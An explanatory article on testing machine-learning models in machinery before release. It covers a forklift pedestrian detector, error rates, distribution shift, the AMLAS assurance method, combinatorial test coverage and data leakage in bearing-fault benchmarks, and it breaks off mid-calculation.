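# Testing machine-learning models on varied data, under human oversight, before they are used in machinery

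## What is tested, and why a good test score can mislead

Testing a machine-learning model before a robot arm, press or forklift goes into service is meant to show how often the model makes mistakes and in what conditions. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from example data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Manufacturers use such models to detect people near a machine, diagnose faults and choose movements. People oversee the testing by choosing the conditions, labelling the examples, investigating failures and deciding on release.

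The example here is an imaginary warehouse forklift with a rear-facing camera and a model that detects people in the images and triggers the brakes. Toyota sells a similar system for new forklifts, SEnS+, which uses computer vision to alert the operator to pedestrians and objects behind the truck and slows the truck by regenerative braking. Toyota's data sheet lists a field of view of 130 degrees and a range of up to 10 metres, and states in the small print that SEnS+ is "not a function to automatically stop a truck". The imaginary forklift does stop automatically, so it needs very different evidence.

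### From camera frame to brake

The camera might take ten frames a second. For each frame, the sensor turns light into a grid of numbers, and the model turns the grid into a list of boxes. Each box has a score between 0 and 1 that roughly measures how closely its contents resemble the people in the training images. Ordinary code then compares each score with a decision threshold, perhaps 0.5, and treats anything above it as a person. The code checks whether that person is inside the zone that matters at the truck's current speed and steering angle. If so, it sends a command to the brakes, and the truck stops over a distance that depends on its load and the floor.

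Any of these steps can go wrong. Dust on the lens or glare from an open loading door can spoil the image before it reaches the model. A pallet can hide a worker completely, leaving the model nothing to detect. The model can score a crouching worker at 0.4, below the threshold, so the system discards the detection. The zone check can also discard a correct detection. Toyota's system widens and narrows its detection range with speed and steering, which reduces needless alerts but also means that someone in plain view of the camera may trigger none. Delay adds to the risk, since a truck moving at 2 metres a second travels 60 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds that processing and brake response might take.

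A test on stored images checks only the model and the threshold. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation on international standards work, note that physical tests cover some things that are hard to reproduce in simulation, such as the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops, but cost and time limit how many can be run. They also distinguish an *error*, a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, from a *failure*, the loss of a required function. One missed frame is an error, and whether it leads to a failure depends on the next few frames and how much room the machine has left to stop.

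### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

Two rates describe a detector's errors. The miss rate is the share of frames with a person in which the detector fails to detect that person. Researchers often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of frames without a person in which the detector reports one. In an invented test, two detectors examine 10,000 frames, 100 of which show a person. One of the detectors never reports anybody.

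| | Silent detector | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a person, detected | 0 | 95 |
| Frames with a person, missed | 100 | 5 |
| Empty frames, false alarm | 0 | 198 |
| Empty frames, correctly passed | 9,900 | 9,702 |
| **Miss rate** | 100% | 5% |
| **False alarm rate** | 0% | 2% |
| **Accuracy (all correct answers ÷ 10,000)** | 99.0% | 98.0% |

The silent detector, which never raises an alarm, has the highest accuracy, but a machine relying on it would not stop for anyone. Accuracy gives each frame the same weight, and 99 frames in 100 are empty, so a program can score 99% just by getting the empty ones right. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although a false alarm causes a jolt and a few seconds' delay, while a miss can result in somebody losing a leg. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls this "safety-agnostic performance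 evaluation" and lists it among the problems with learned perception.

False alarms still matter. The working detector raises 293 alarms, and about two in three are false. The whole test lasts under 17 minutes at ten frames a second, so even if the false alarms come in bunches, an operator would probably soon want to switch the detector off. Lowering the threshold catches more people but adds more false alarms. A detector that always reports a person never misses one, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

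The miss rate is an average, so it can hide failures to detect the people who most need the machine to stop. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes a set of images, recorded in orchards, for testing person detection on farm machinery. Images of a mannequin posed as a person falling or lying in the machine's path form a separate group called unusual poses, which makes up about one seventeenth of the data from the orange groves. A detector that missed everyone in this group and nobody else would have an overall miss rate of only about 6% on that data.

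A rate per frame also doesn't translate directly into a rate per encounter, because misses don't fall at random. Whatever made the crouching worker hard to detect in one frame is mostly still there a tenth of a second later. If the forklift's 5% misses did fall at random, five in a row would occur about once in three million tries. The real chance is higher, and five missed frames at 2 metres a second use up a metre of stopping distance.

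### What a test set can stand for

Developers usually divide their labelled images into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The validation set helps the developers choose between versions of the model, decide when to stop training and set the threshold. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to measure the finished model's performance. They take care that no information about the test set reaches the model earlier, because this data leakage would inflate the score.

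*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' full-text edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, cautions that machine-learning developers and safety engineers use "validation" to mean different things. Developers mean a step within training, while safety engineers mean part of the case that the system is safe. Two departments at a forklift maker could therefore both report that validation is complete when only the safety engineers have examined the forklift.

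The logic of the held-back test set fits in two lines, which Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, set out as follows. Let *h* be the model, *x* an image, *y* its correct label, and *D* the probability distribution from which images and labels come:

- True error: R(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y, for (x, y) drawn from D.
- Test error: R̂(h) = (number of test images with h(x) ≠ y) ÷ (number of test images).

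Nobody can compute the true error without knowing *D*, which is unknown, so the test error serves as an estimate. The estimate is valid if the test images come from *D*, but it is useful to a warehouse owner only if next year's frames also come from *D*. Shuffling a set of images and splitting it at random more or less guarantees that the training and test images share a distribution, but it does not support the prediction that the warehouse will continue to resemble those images.

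Models can still make errors when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) reports an accuracy of about 91% for the best image classifier then listed on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, on test images assumed to share the training distribution. Mohseni and colleagues call the error rate on the test set residual error and distinguish it from operational error, the error rate in actual use.

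Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets in use. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, causes include seasonal change, different lighting and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. For the forklift, the cause could be winter coats, a new racking layout or a second camera supplier. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) points out that even a perfect algorithm would face inputs that change over time, for instance as manufacturers bring out vehicles with a new look.

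Some of the evidence comes from cars, which fall outside EU machinery law but use a similar chain from sensor to brake. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, rates automatic pedestrian braking with a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers. The Honda CR-V held an "advanced" rating for night-time performance, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The institute then tested three 2023 models with the dummy in different clothes. It drove each car at 25 miles an hour towards the dummy as it crossed the road dressed in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The lighting ranged from none to 20 lux.

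Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and that neither car slowed at all for the reflective strips. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. These trials don't show the cause, which could be gaps in the training data, the way a sensor handles reflected light, or the logic that runs after the sensor. The Forester's result suggests that the problem with reflective clothing can be solved. But the CR-V's rating gave buyers no warning that the car might not brake for someone in a reflective jacket, which is what the people behind the truck wear in many warehouses.

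Later tests of four vehicles by the motoring organisation AAA are consistent with these findings. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, and that high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases but completely prevented detection in others.

Posture can have a similar effect. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes three times: with an original human figure, with four new figures standing upright, and with the same new figures in less common poses. The detector's recall was lower on the third version than on the second, though only the poses differed. A crouching figure takes up less height in the image, but that alone could not account for the drop. The researchers had adapted the detector on only 200 training images and the scenes were synthetic, so the size of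 the drop is a poor guide to how a commercial forklift would perform, but the finding that recall fell is harder to dismiss.

### No complete specification to test against

Testers of ordinary safety software start from a written specification. Suppose a laser scanner must cut the drive power whenever it measures an object closer than 1.5 metres. A tester can try 1.49 and 1.51 metres, unplug the scanner, and trace each result to a sentence in the specification and a line of code.

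An engineer can specify that a person detector must "detect every person within 10 metres", but nobody can list the patterns of pixels that count as a person, which is why the model has to learn them from data. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes the selection of training data as the replacement for a formal specification, so testers cannot trace individual behaviours to individual requirements. Adding images of crouching workers to deal with one hazard may also change how the model performs on people carrying boxes, so testers need to recheck other behaviours after each fix.

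Mohseni and colleagues warn that a model may learn something other than what its designers wanted. They also cite a review of automotive safety standards, which found that about 40% of the software safety methods did not apply to learned models. Developers usually apply a partial remedy, either specifying which conditions the image data must cover or splitting the task into smaller ones that are easier to define.

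### Known risk and missing knowledge

A definition of safety from older engineering literature helps clarify what a test score covers. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) adapts it to learned models, defining safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. A harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity passes some threshold, so most needless stops by the forklift would not qualify. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that somebody could obtain in principle, though perhaps not in practice, and it leaves the probabilities wholly or partly unknown.

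The forklift's 5% miss rate for upright workers in good light is a risk: combined with how often people step behind the truck and how badly a collision hurts them, it gives an expected harm. If the test set contains no workers wrapped in reflective foil, the chance of missing one is an uncertainty, because there is no data from which to calculate a miss rate.

Standard training methods minimise average loss over the training examples, and Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that this is often not enough for safety. The examples may come from the wrong distribution. Even if the distribution is right, the examples may not cover its low-probability regions, where the model's output depends on assumptions built into the learning method. A particular machine also meets only a finite number of situations, so its results can be much worse than the average. The usual loss function also measures the distance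 between a prediction and the truth without accounting for whether anyone gets hurt.

Some decision theorists would reject the division, as the two authors acknowledge, because they think probabilities can express any uncertainty. An engineer could put a figure of 2% on the foil case. But the division still seems worth keeping for testing, whoever is right about the theory, because a measured 2% and a guessed 2% require different work. Another 10,000 ordinary frames will make the measurement more precise but won't improve the guess.

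### Advice, control and protection

How much missing knowledge is tolerable depends on what the model is used for. Some models are used only to advise people. *Toolbox Spotter* (2021), for example, describes a camera and alert system for heavy machinery that supplements a site's existing safety procedures and leaves the response to people. The evidence for such a system must also cover those people, including whether the driver notices the buzzer in time and still reacts to it after fifty false alarms.

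Other models control movement, as when software sets the forklift's speed while a separate laser scanner can stop the truck. The priority is then to show that the scanner works whatever the model commands. The model still needs testing, because a poor one will trigger the scanner more often. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives an example classification in which usage level C covers techniques outside the safety function that raise or lower the demand on it, and level D covers techniques with no effect on the safety function.

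The requirements are much stricter when the model performs a safety function, which the same text defines as one intended to reach or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. Egawa and Mariani give emergency and protective stops as examples. A model that makes automated decisions inside a safety-related system is at level A1, and one that only supports diagnosis there is at A2. If the warehouse relies on the camera to keep the forklift off people, the manufacturer needs more than a miss rate on stored images. It also needs evidence about the dangerous failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation, for the whole chain from lens to brake.

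Designers can sometimes build a machine that stops for people without needing to recognise them. The autonomous construction forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) detects obstacles by clustering laser measurements into objects of any kind, predicts whether their paths will cross its own, and stops if so.

A model's job can also change while the software stays the same. If a manager removes the barrier beside a walkway because the trucks now brake for people, pedestrians then depend on a model that was tested only as an extra safeguard.

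### Two kinds of human oversight

Success in overseeing testing is poor evidence of success in supervising the machine in use, and vice versa. Engineers oversee testing at a desk before release. They can spend an afternoon on one image of a worker the model failed to detect, collect more images like it, or refuse to release the model. In use, the operator on the truck or somebody watching remotely has to step in while the machine is moving.

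Whether a person can usefully intervene depends mainly on how much time there is. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider manual intervention suitable when time scales are long enough, but when the response must come within milliseconds, they accept only an automatic stop, such as a dead man's switch. The forklift falls in between, since a truck moving at 2 metres a second reaches a person 4 metres away in two seconds. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a human supervisor sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can even increase it. Its example is a driver who takes over from a cautious self-driving car without realising that there is black ice on the road.

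After an emergency stop, the forklift in *ADAPT* stays put until an operator tells it to resume. This decision is easier to supervise because the operator has time to look around. Catching a missed detection is much harder, because no buzzer sounds and the first sign may be a truck that hasn't slowed down.

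## Turning working conditions into a test plan

A test plan for the forklift starts from a possible accident in which the truck reverses into somebody because the model failed to detect them. Engineers look for such accidents through hazard analysis, asking what would have to go wrong, how badly it could hurt someone and what the machine must do to prevent it. Here, the truck must stop before it reaches anyone in its path. Engineers cannot check the model against that requirement directly, because the model only turns images into boxes and scores. They still have to decide how far away the model must detect people, in what lighting, clothing and postures, and how often it may miss them.

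A manufacturer can make up for some of the missing specification by stating the operating conditions, meaning the range of places, lighting, people, loads and machine states in which people may use the machine. (Carmakers call this the operational design domain.) *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) points out that a specification can cover an infinite number of cases, while a training set is always incomplete and may not even be representative. From the operating conditions, the manufacturer can at least write requirements that a tester can check, such as that the model must detect people crouching in dim light 8 metres away.

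### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for getting from hazards to tests. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised it. The method produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Each stage supplies some of the evidence and the part of the argument that relies on it.

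| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole machine; descriptions of the machine, its surroundings and the model's role | Safety requirements for the learned component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and results of validating them |
| 3. Data | The model requirements | Data requirements, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results |
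| 4. Learning | Model requirements, development data, internal test data | A model, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements, verification data | Verification results and a justification of the data |
| 6. Deployment | The model, the target hardware, descriptions of the machine and its surroundings | A log of assumptions, and results of tests on the integrated machine |

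Teams usually go through some stages more than once. If verification shows that the model misses people in fog, the team may have to collect more images, retrain the model or reconsider the requirement.

AMLAS starts after the hazard analysis and takes its results as given, including how much risk is acceptable. If the analysts never considered that someone might be lying behind the truck, a team can complete all six stages without noticing the omission.

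### From a hazard to a number

Suppose the forklift reverses at 2 metres a second and its camera takes ten frames a second. The engineers decide that the truck should brake once the model has detected a person in three of the last five frames, which takes up to 0.5 seconds. Processing and brake response take another 0.3 seconds. With a heavy load on a slippery floor, the truck loses 1 metre a second of speed every second. The distance it needs is then:

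- Travel before braking: 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6 metres
- Braking: 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres
- Safety margin: 0.4 metres
- Total: 4 metres

With these invented figures, the requirement for the model could read: "In any five consecutive frames showing a person within 4 metres, the model shall detect that person in at least three." This allows more misses overall than requiring the model to detect people in 95% of frames, but never more than two in a row. Under the 95% rule, all the misses could involve the same worker.

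AMLAS calls for performance requirements, which set the score a model must achieve, and robustness requirements, which list the conditions in which it must still achieve that score. In the 2025 version's example of stop-sign detection, domain experts help set the limits for rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and obscured or damaged signs.

The engineers then need to validate the requirements by checking that a model meeting them would make the machine safe. Hawkins and colleagues describe expert review and simulation as the most common ways to do this. In a review, people who know the work read the requirements and look for gaps. A warehouse supervisor might point out that workers may be walking towards the truck. Braking takes 2 seconds, so the whole stop can last 2.8 seconds, and someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers another 3.9 metres in that time. The model therefore has to detect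 people from nearly 8 metres away.

To check the requirement in simulation, engineers build a virtual truck whose detector only just meets it, including the misses it allows, and run the truck through a set of scenarios. If the truck hits someone, the requirement is wrong, however well the real model performs. But a simulation with only stationary workers would have passed the 4-metre version of the requirement, so this method also depends on somebody thinking to include a walking worker.

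### The pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through such a chain for a self-driving car, using an existing five-stage process. They started with the requirement that the car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and from this derived requirements for the detector. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify anyone on it or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in no more than one frame in five and must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. It must do this in all the operating conditions (UK roads in daylight and variable weather) and despite specified faults such as a scratched lens.

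The 50 metres looks like a mistake. The researchers assume that the car brakes from 60 kilometres an hour and loses about 20 kilometres an hour every second, so it stops in three seconds. Slowing steadily, it would cover 25 metres. It would cover 50 only if it didn't slow down at all. The extra 25 metres could allow for a delay of 1.5 seconds before braking, but the paper attributes the whole 50 metres to braking. The longer distance also makes the detector's task harder, because people twice as far away appear half as tall in the image. An expert review should catch this kind of mistake.

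Size in the image mattered a great deal. The researchers trained a detector on JAAD, a public set of driving videos, and measured its log-average miss rate, an average over a range of false alarm levels.

| Pedestrian's height in pixels | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
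| 200–400 | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400–600 | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

The overall figure, for everyone taller than 50 pixels, was 29%. In every column of the table, people who appeared tallest in the images, generally those nearest the camera, were missed more often than those 200 to 400 pixels tall. A test plan that treated distance as the main difficulty would probably include few people very close to the camera, whom a reversing forklift has the least time to avoid.

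Oddly, the miss rate for the smallest fully visible pedestrians was lower in the snow images, at 39.3%. This is poor evidence that snow helps detection, because the images showed snow only on the ground and most of the videos came from one location.

None of these figures tests the requirement of at most one miss in five frames. The researchers had no system for following each person from frame to frame, so they left that test for future work.

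### Four criteria for the data

Requirements for the model lead to requirements for the images. AMLAS groups the image requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Gauerhof and colleagues used the same criteria to write 14 requirements and checked the JAAD dataset against them.

Relevance means that the data match the intended surroundings and equipment. The JAAD videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so they lack some British types of crossing, and nobody in them carries an umbrella or wears a waterproof jacket. The researchers accepted the cameras because the resolution was compatible and the mounting position was close enough. That seems generous for the cameras themselves, since they also warn that lenses differ in distortion and note that JAAD's makers used consumer video cameras. A forklift maker using somebody else's images would have the same problem.

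A dataset is complete if it covers the stated range of conditions. The JAAD dataset includes rain and snow but no fog or running pedestrians. Most of the people in it are too close to the car to test detection at 50 metres.

Accuracy depends largely on the labels. Annotators draw a box around each person, which must contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that could. If a box leaves out an arm, a model that copies the mistake could appear to meet the 50-centimetre requirement while breaching it. The researchers could not judge whether JAAD's labels were good enough because they found too little information about how its makers had checked the boxes.

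Balance refers to how many examples the data contains of each condition. One image of a crouching worker might satisfy a loosely written completeness requirement but would be a poor basis for training or testing. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

The researchers judged that the data set clearly met only two of the 14 requirements, both about the camera. They had expected a public data set to fall short. The exercise still seems useful because it turned a vague worry about the data into a list of things to film.

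### Data for breaking the model

AMLAS uses "development data" for the training and validation sets, and "internal test data" for the developers' own test set. It adds another set, the verification data, collected by people who look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The developers do not see this data. If they saw an image in which the model had missed a worker behind shrink-wrap, they could train a model to get that image right without fixing the problem for other workers behind shrink-wrap.

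In the 2025 version, verification data need not be balanced or complete, and tend to over-represent difficult cases. This helps to find faults, but the miss rate on such a set is not a good estimate of the miss rate in an ordinary working week. To estimate that as well, a manufacturer needs a separate representative sample, or at least a record of how common each difficult case is.

The 2025 version also reworks the deployment stage. The team records its assumptions about the hardware, the software libraries and the inputs the model will receive, then checks them on the real machine. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, engineers develop a model with one library and use another to convert it for a smaller computer. The converted model stores its internal numbers less precisely, which may make it less accurate, so the team repeats the verification tests on the smaller computer. The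 forklift's test results would likewise apply only to the version of the model that runs on the truck.

Other teams have tried this method or a similar one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) draws lessons from a driverless regional train, where a learned model could take over the driver's job of watching for obstacles on the track. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* is the closest to the forklift example. It deals with industrial environments and moves from safety requirements to data collection, performance evaluation and then mitigation.

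Paterson and colleagues describe the published studies as "some evidence of applicability", which is much weaker than evidence that the method prevents accidents. They also list open questions, including how to define precise metrics and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds. A manufacturer that follows every stage may still have to argue about how much data is enough.

### Counting combinations

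Part of that argument is about combinations of conditions. The forklift's engineers might divide its operating conditions like this:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Lighting | Bright, normal, dim, glare from a door |
| Clothing | Dark, light, reflective jacket, winter coat, rain cape |
| Posture | Standing, walking, bending, crouching, lying |
| Occlusion | None, a quarter, half, three quarters |
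| Distance | 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 metres |
| Lens | Clean, dusty, scratched |

Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 4 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 combinations. Paterson and colleagues' six factors for stop signs give 1,728, and their example data requirement calls for samples of every viable one. Hawkins and colleagues get 16,856 in an example that combines 43 types of road sign with different weather, times of day and amounts of occlusion. They concede that most practical systems cannot achieve completeness, and expect the developer to identify the gaps and explain why they don't undermine the safety case.

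Combinatorial testing makes the problem smaller by covering every combination of a few factors at a time. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, define the measure, where *t* is the number of factors taken together:

t-way coverage = (valid t-way combinations of values that appear in the tests) ÷ (all valid t-way combinations of values)

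With *t* = 2, called pairwise testing, the forklift's test plan must cover 259 pairs of values, such as "crouching, dim" or "reflective jacket, dusty lens". Each test sets one value for each of the six factors, so it covers 15 pairs. Clothing and posture alone form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, and each test can cover only one of them, so the plan needs at least 25 tests.

In this case, 25 tests are also enough. The testers can number the levels of clothing and posture from 0 to 4 and make one test for each of the 25 pairs (*i*, *j*), where *i* is the clothing level and *j* is the posture level. The levels of lighting, occlusion, distance and lens are the remainders after dividing *i* + *j*, *i* + 2*j*, *i* + 3*j* and *i* + 4*j* by 5. Any two of a test's six numbers determine *i* and *j*, so for any two factors, every pair of numbers occurs in exactly one test. If a factor has fewer than five levels,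 the testers can replace the surplus numbers with any of its levels.

A pairwise plan needs far fewer than 4,800 tests and can still find real problems. It pairs reflective clothing with every level of lighting, so it would include the kind of scene in which two cars failed the IIHS trials.

### What 25 tests leave out

Pairwise testing can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. The model might detect crouching workers in dim light, reflective jackets in dim light, and crouching workers in reflective jackets, yet miss a crouching worker in a reflective jacket in dim light. Clothing, posture and lighting form 100 three-way combinations, and the 25 tests cover only a quarter of them. Across all six factors, there are 1,423 three-way combinations, and the tests cover at most 500, or 35%. Covering them all would take at least 100 tests, which still seems reasonable for a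 function that prevents a truck from hitting people.

One example of each combination is also too few to test a learned model. According to Lanus, Lee and colleagues, in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, many faults in traditional software are deterministic, so a combination that triggers one needs to appear only once in the tests. But a model that misses one in five crouching workers in dim light will pass a single test of that pair 80% of the time. The 25 tests are therefore better treated as 25 kinds of scene, each needing many images. The number of images depends on the failure rate the manufacturer wants to claim. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, lists newer measures that account for how often combinations occur.

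Testers also have to find the cause of a failed test. Any of the 15 pairs in the scene could be responsible, so they have to change one factor at a time until the model detects the person again.

Coverage is also a weak measure because the people being graded choose the factors and levels, which determine the total number of pairs. Suppose the testers reach 100% pairwise coverage with images all taken on a dry floor. Somebody then notices that lamps reflect off wet concrete and adds the floor as a seventh factor, with the levels dry and wet. This adds 50 pairs, making 309, of which the existing tests cover 284. Coverage falls to 92%, which still looks respectable even though nobody has tested the model on a wet floor.

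The choice of levels has a similar effect. "Dim" could cover everything from a shaded aisle to near darkness, and one image anywhere in that range would count as covering it. Hawkins and colleagues say that anyone who divides a continuous quantity into levels should justify the divisions. Excluding combinations as impossible also shrinks the denominator, so a reviewer should check that they are.

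A longer checklist can help testers find missing factors. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision. Nobody could test every combination of these hazards, but an engineer could read the list in a day or two and pick out those that occur in warehouses.

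### Using coverage to compare data sets

Researchers at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have adapted these measures to machine-learning data. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) give an overview of their uses across the life of a system. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) uses images of handwritten digits to show that coverage can help select demanding test sets. Warehouse images would take more work. Someone would have to record the lighting, clothing, posture and other features of each frame before counting the combinations, and errors in those records would distort the count.

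Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure of the difference between two data sets and illustrated its use for predicting how a model trained on one will perform on the other. The result depends on which data set is used for training. Suppose images from warehouse A cover 240 of the forklift's 259 pairs and images from warehouse B cover 200, with 195 pairs in both. A model trained in A and moved to B would encounter five pairs that were missing from its training data, while a model trained in B and moved to A would encounter 45 and so have more chances to go wrong.

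The manufacturer can also use the missing pairs to decide what to photograph next. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* recommends using coverage to choose samples for retraining and to find gaps in training data, which even very large collections can have. A few hundred images of the 45 missing pairs may well be more useful than another 100,000 of people standing upright in good light. But coverage measures only the data, so the figure would be the same even if the model failed all 25 tests.

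## Testing on data from several sources

A test set can reach 100% coverage with images almost identical to the training images, but the score would then mostly measure how well the model remembers those images. A test can estimate how the model will do on new data only if the test examples are independent of the training examples. Recordings from machines often aren't independent, because a machine produces data in long runs and neighbouring moments in a run look much alike.

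Suppose the forklift's developers film 300 frames of a worker walking behind the truck for 30 seconds. They shuffle the frames and set a fifth aside for testing. The two neighbours of a test frame, taken a tenth of a second before and after it, are both in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). About 96% of the test frames therefore have a near-copy in the training set, and the model can get them right by memorising an orange jacket in front of a particular rack. This is called data leakage. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) describe it as a spurious link between inputs and answers caused by flaws in collecting, sampling or processing the data.

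The remedy is to split the data by whatever the frames have in common. At a minimum, this means keeping each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set. But the same worker may appear in several recordings, and the same racking in all of them, so the developers may have to keep all data from some people, trucks or warehouses out of training. Which of these they hold out depends on what the manufacturer wants to claim. To claim that the model works in unfamiliar warehouses, for example, the manufacturer has to test it in warehouses that were left out of training.

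### What happened when researchers split by bearing

Research on bearing faults shows how much the split can matter. A rolling bearing consists of an inner and an outer ring with balls between them, and damage to any of these parts changes how the machine vibrates. Researchers train models to recognise the damage from vibration recordings. They most often use data from a test rig at Case Western Reserve University (CWRU).

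*Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes how the experimenters made the dataset's recordings. They used electrical discharges to cut small pits, 7 to 28 thousandths of an inch across, into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. They mounted each damaged bearing at one end of a motor, with a healthy bearing at the other end, and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads. The dataset therefore contains many recordings of rather few bearings, and all the healthy data come from a single pair.

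Researchers cut the recordings into short windows before training. Ten seconds at 12,000 samples a second gives about 230 windows if each is 2,048 samples long and overlaps the next by 75%. Shuffling these windows before splitting them puts pieces of the same vibration in both the training and test sets, and many of these pieces share most of their samples. Splitting by motor load avoids this, but the same bearings still appear in both sets, so a model can learn the signature of one damaged bearing and recognise it at another load. Only a split by physical bearing tests whether the model can find damage in a bearing that was not in the training data.

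Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, used neural networks to compare a split by load with a split by fault size, which keeps each damaged bearing in either the training data or the test data. Rosa and colleagues report that accuracy was 95% with the split by load and 53% with the split by fault size. *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023) compared a random split with a split by bearing for simpler methods. The accuracy of one method fell from 85.8% with the random split to 69.5% with the split by bearing. Even the lower scores in both studies were probably too high, because the same healthy bearings still appeared in the training and test data.

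In these comparisons, moving some bearings out of the training set leaves the model with fewer to learn from, which could lower its score even without leakage. Vieira and colleagues therefore trained each model once and changed only the test data. Their scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), roughly the chance that the model ranks a random example with a given fault above a random example without it. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows the average over the fault types for a neural network trained on raw vibration signals. The Paderborn and Ottawa data come from two other university collections.

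| Test data | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 63.2% | 54.3% | 87.3% |
| Includes training bearings at another load, speed or severity | 100% | 86.9% | 90.2% |
| Includes training bearings in the same conditions, recorded again | – | 98.6% | – |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 100% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

Each CWRU model was trained on only three recordings, one for each type of fault. It still got a perfect score on the same three bearings at other loads.

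The CWRU gap may also be due to the unseen bearings having pits of a different size from those in training. Natural wear also varies between bearings, and the Paderborn tests used only healthy bearings and naturally worn ones. A factory hardly needs to separate the two causes, because the next bearing to fail will also have its own kind of damage. The Ottawa gap is smaller, probably partly because the experimenters recorded each bearing both healthy and damaged, so a model could not tell whether a bearing was damaged just by recognising it.

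Models can score higher than the lowest figures, which Vieira and colleagues got without tuning. With tuning and better-prepared inputs, their models reached 79.6% on unseen Paderborn bearings. They also mention studies that apparently kept the Paderborn bearings separate and got much better results, including 98.3% accuracy in the original paper, but they could not reproduce those results.

The CWRU data has only one healthy pair, so nobody can split it cleanly while treating "healthy" as a class to learn. Rosa and colleagues avoided this problem by training a yes-or-no detector for each type of fault. Recordings of the other faults serve as negative examples, so the healthy pair can stay in the test set.

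### Choosing the wrong model

Leakage can also make the worse of two models look better. Vieira and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data for 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three measurements rise by 1.5 units when a bearing is faulty, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging them cuts the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.577, and the best threshold lies halfway between the healthy and faulty averages, 0.75 from each. A method that relies only on signs of the fault therefore has a maximum accuracy:

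Φ(0.75 ÷ 0.577) = Φ(1.30) ≈ 90.3%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution lying below z standard deviations from the mean.

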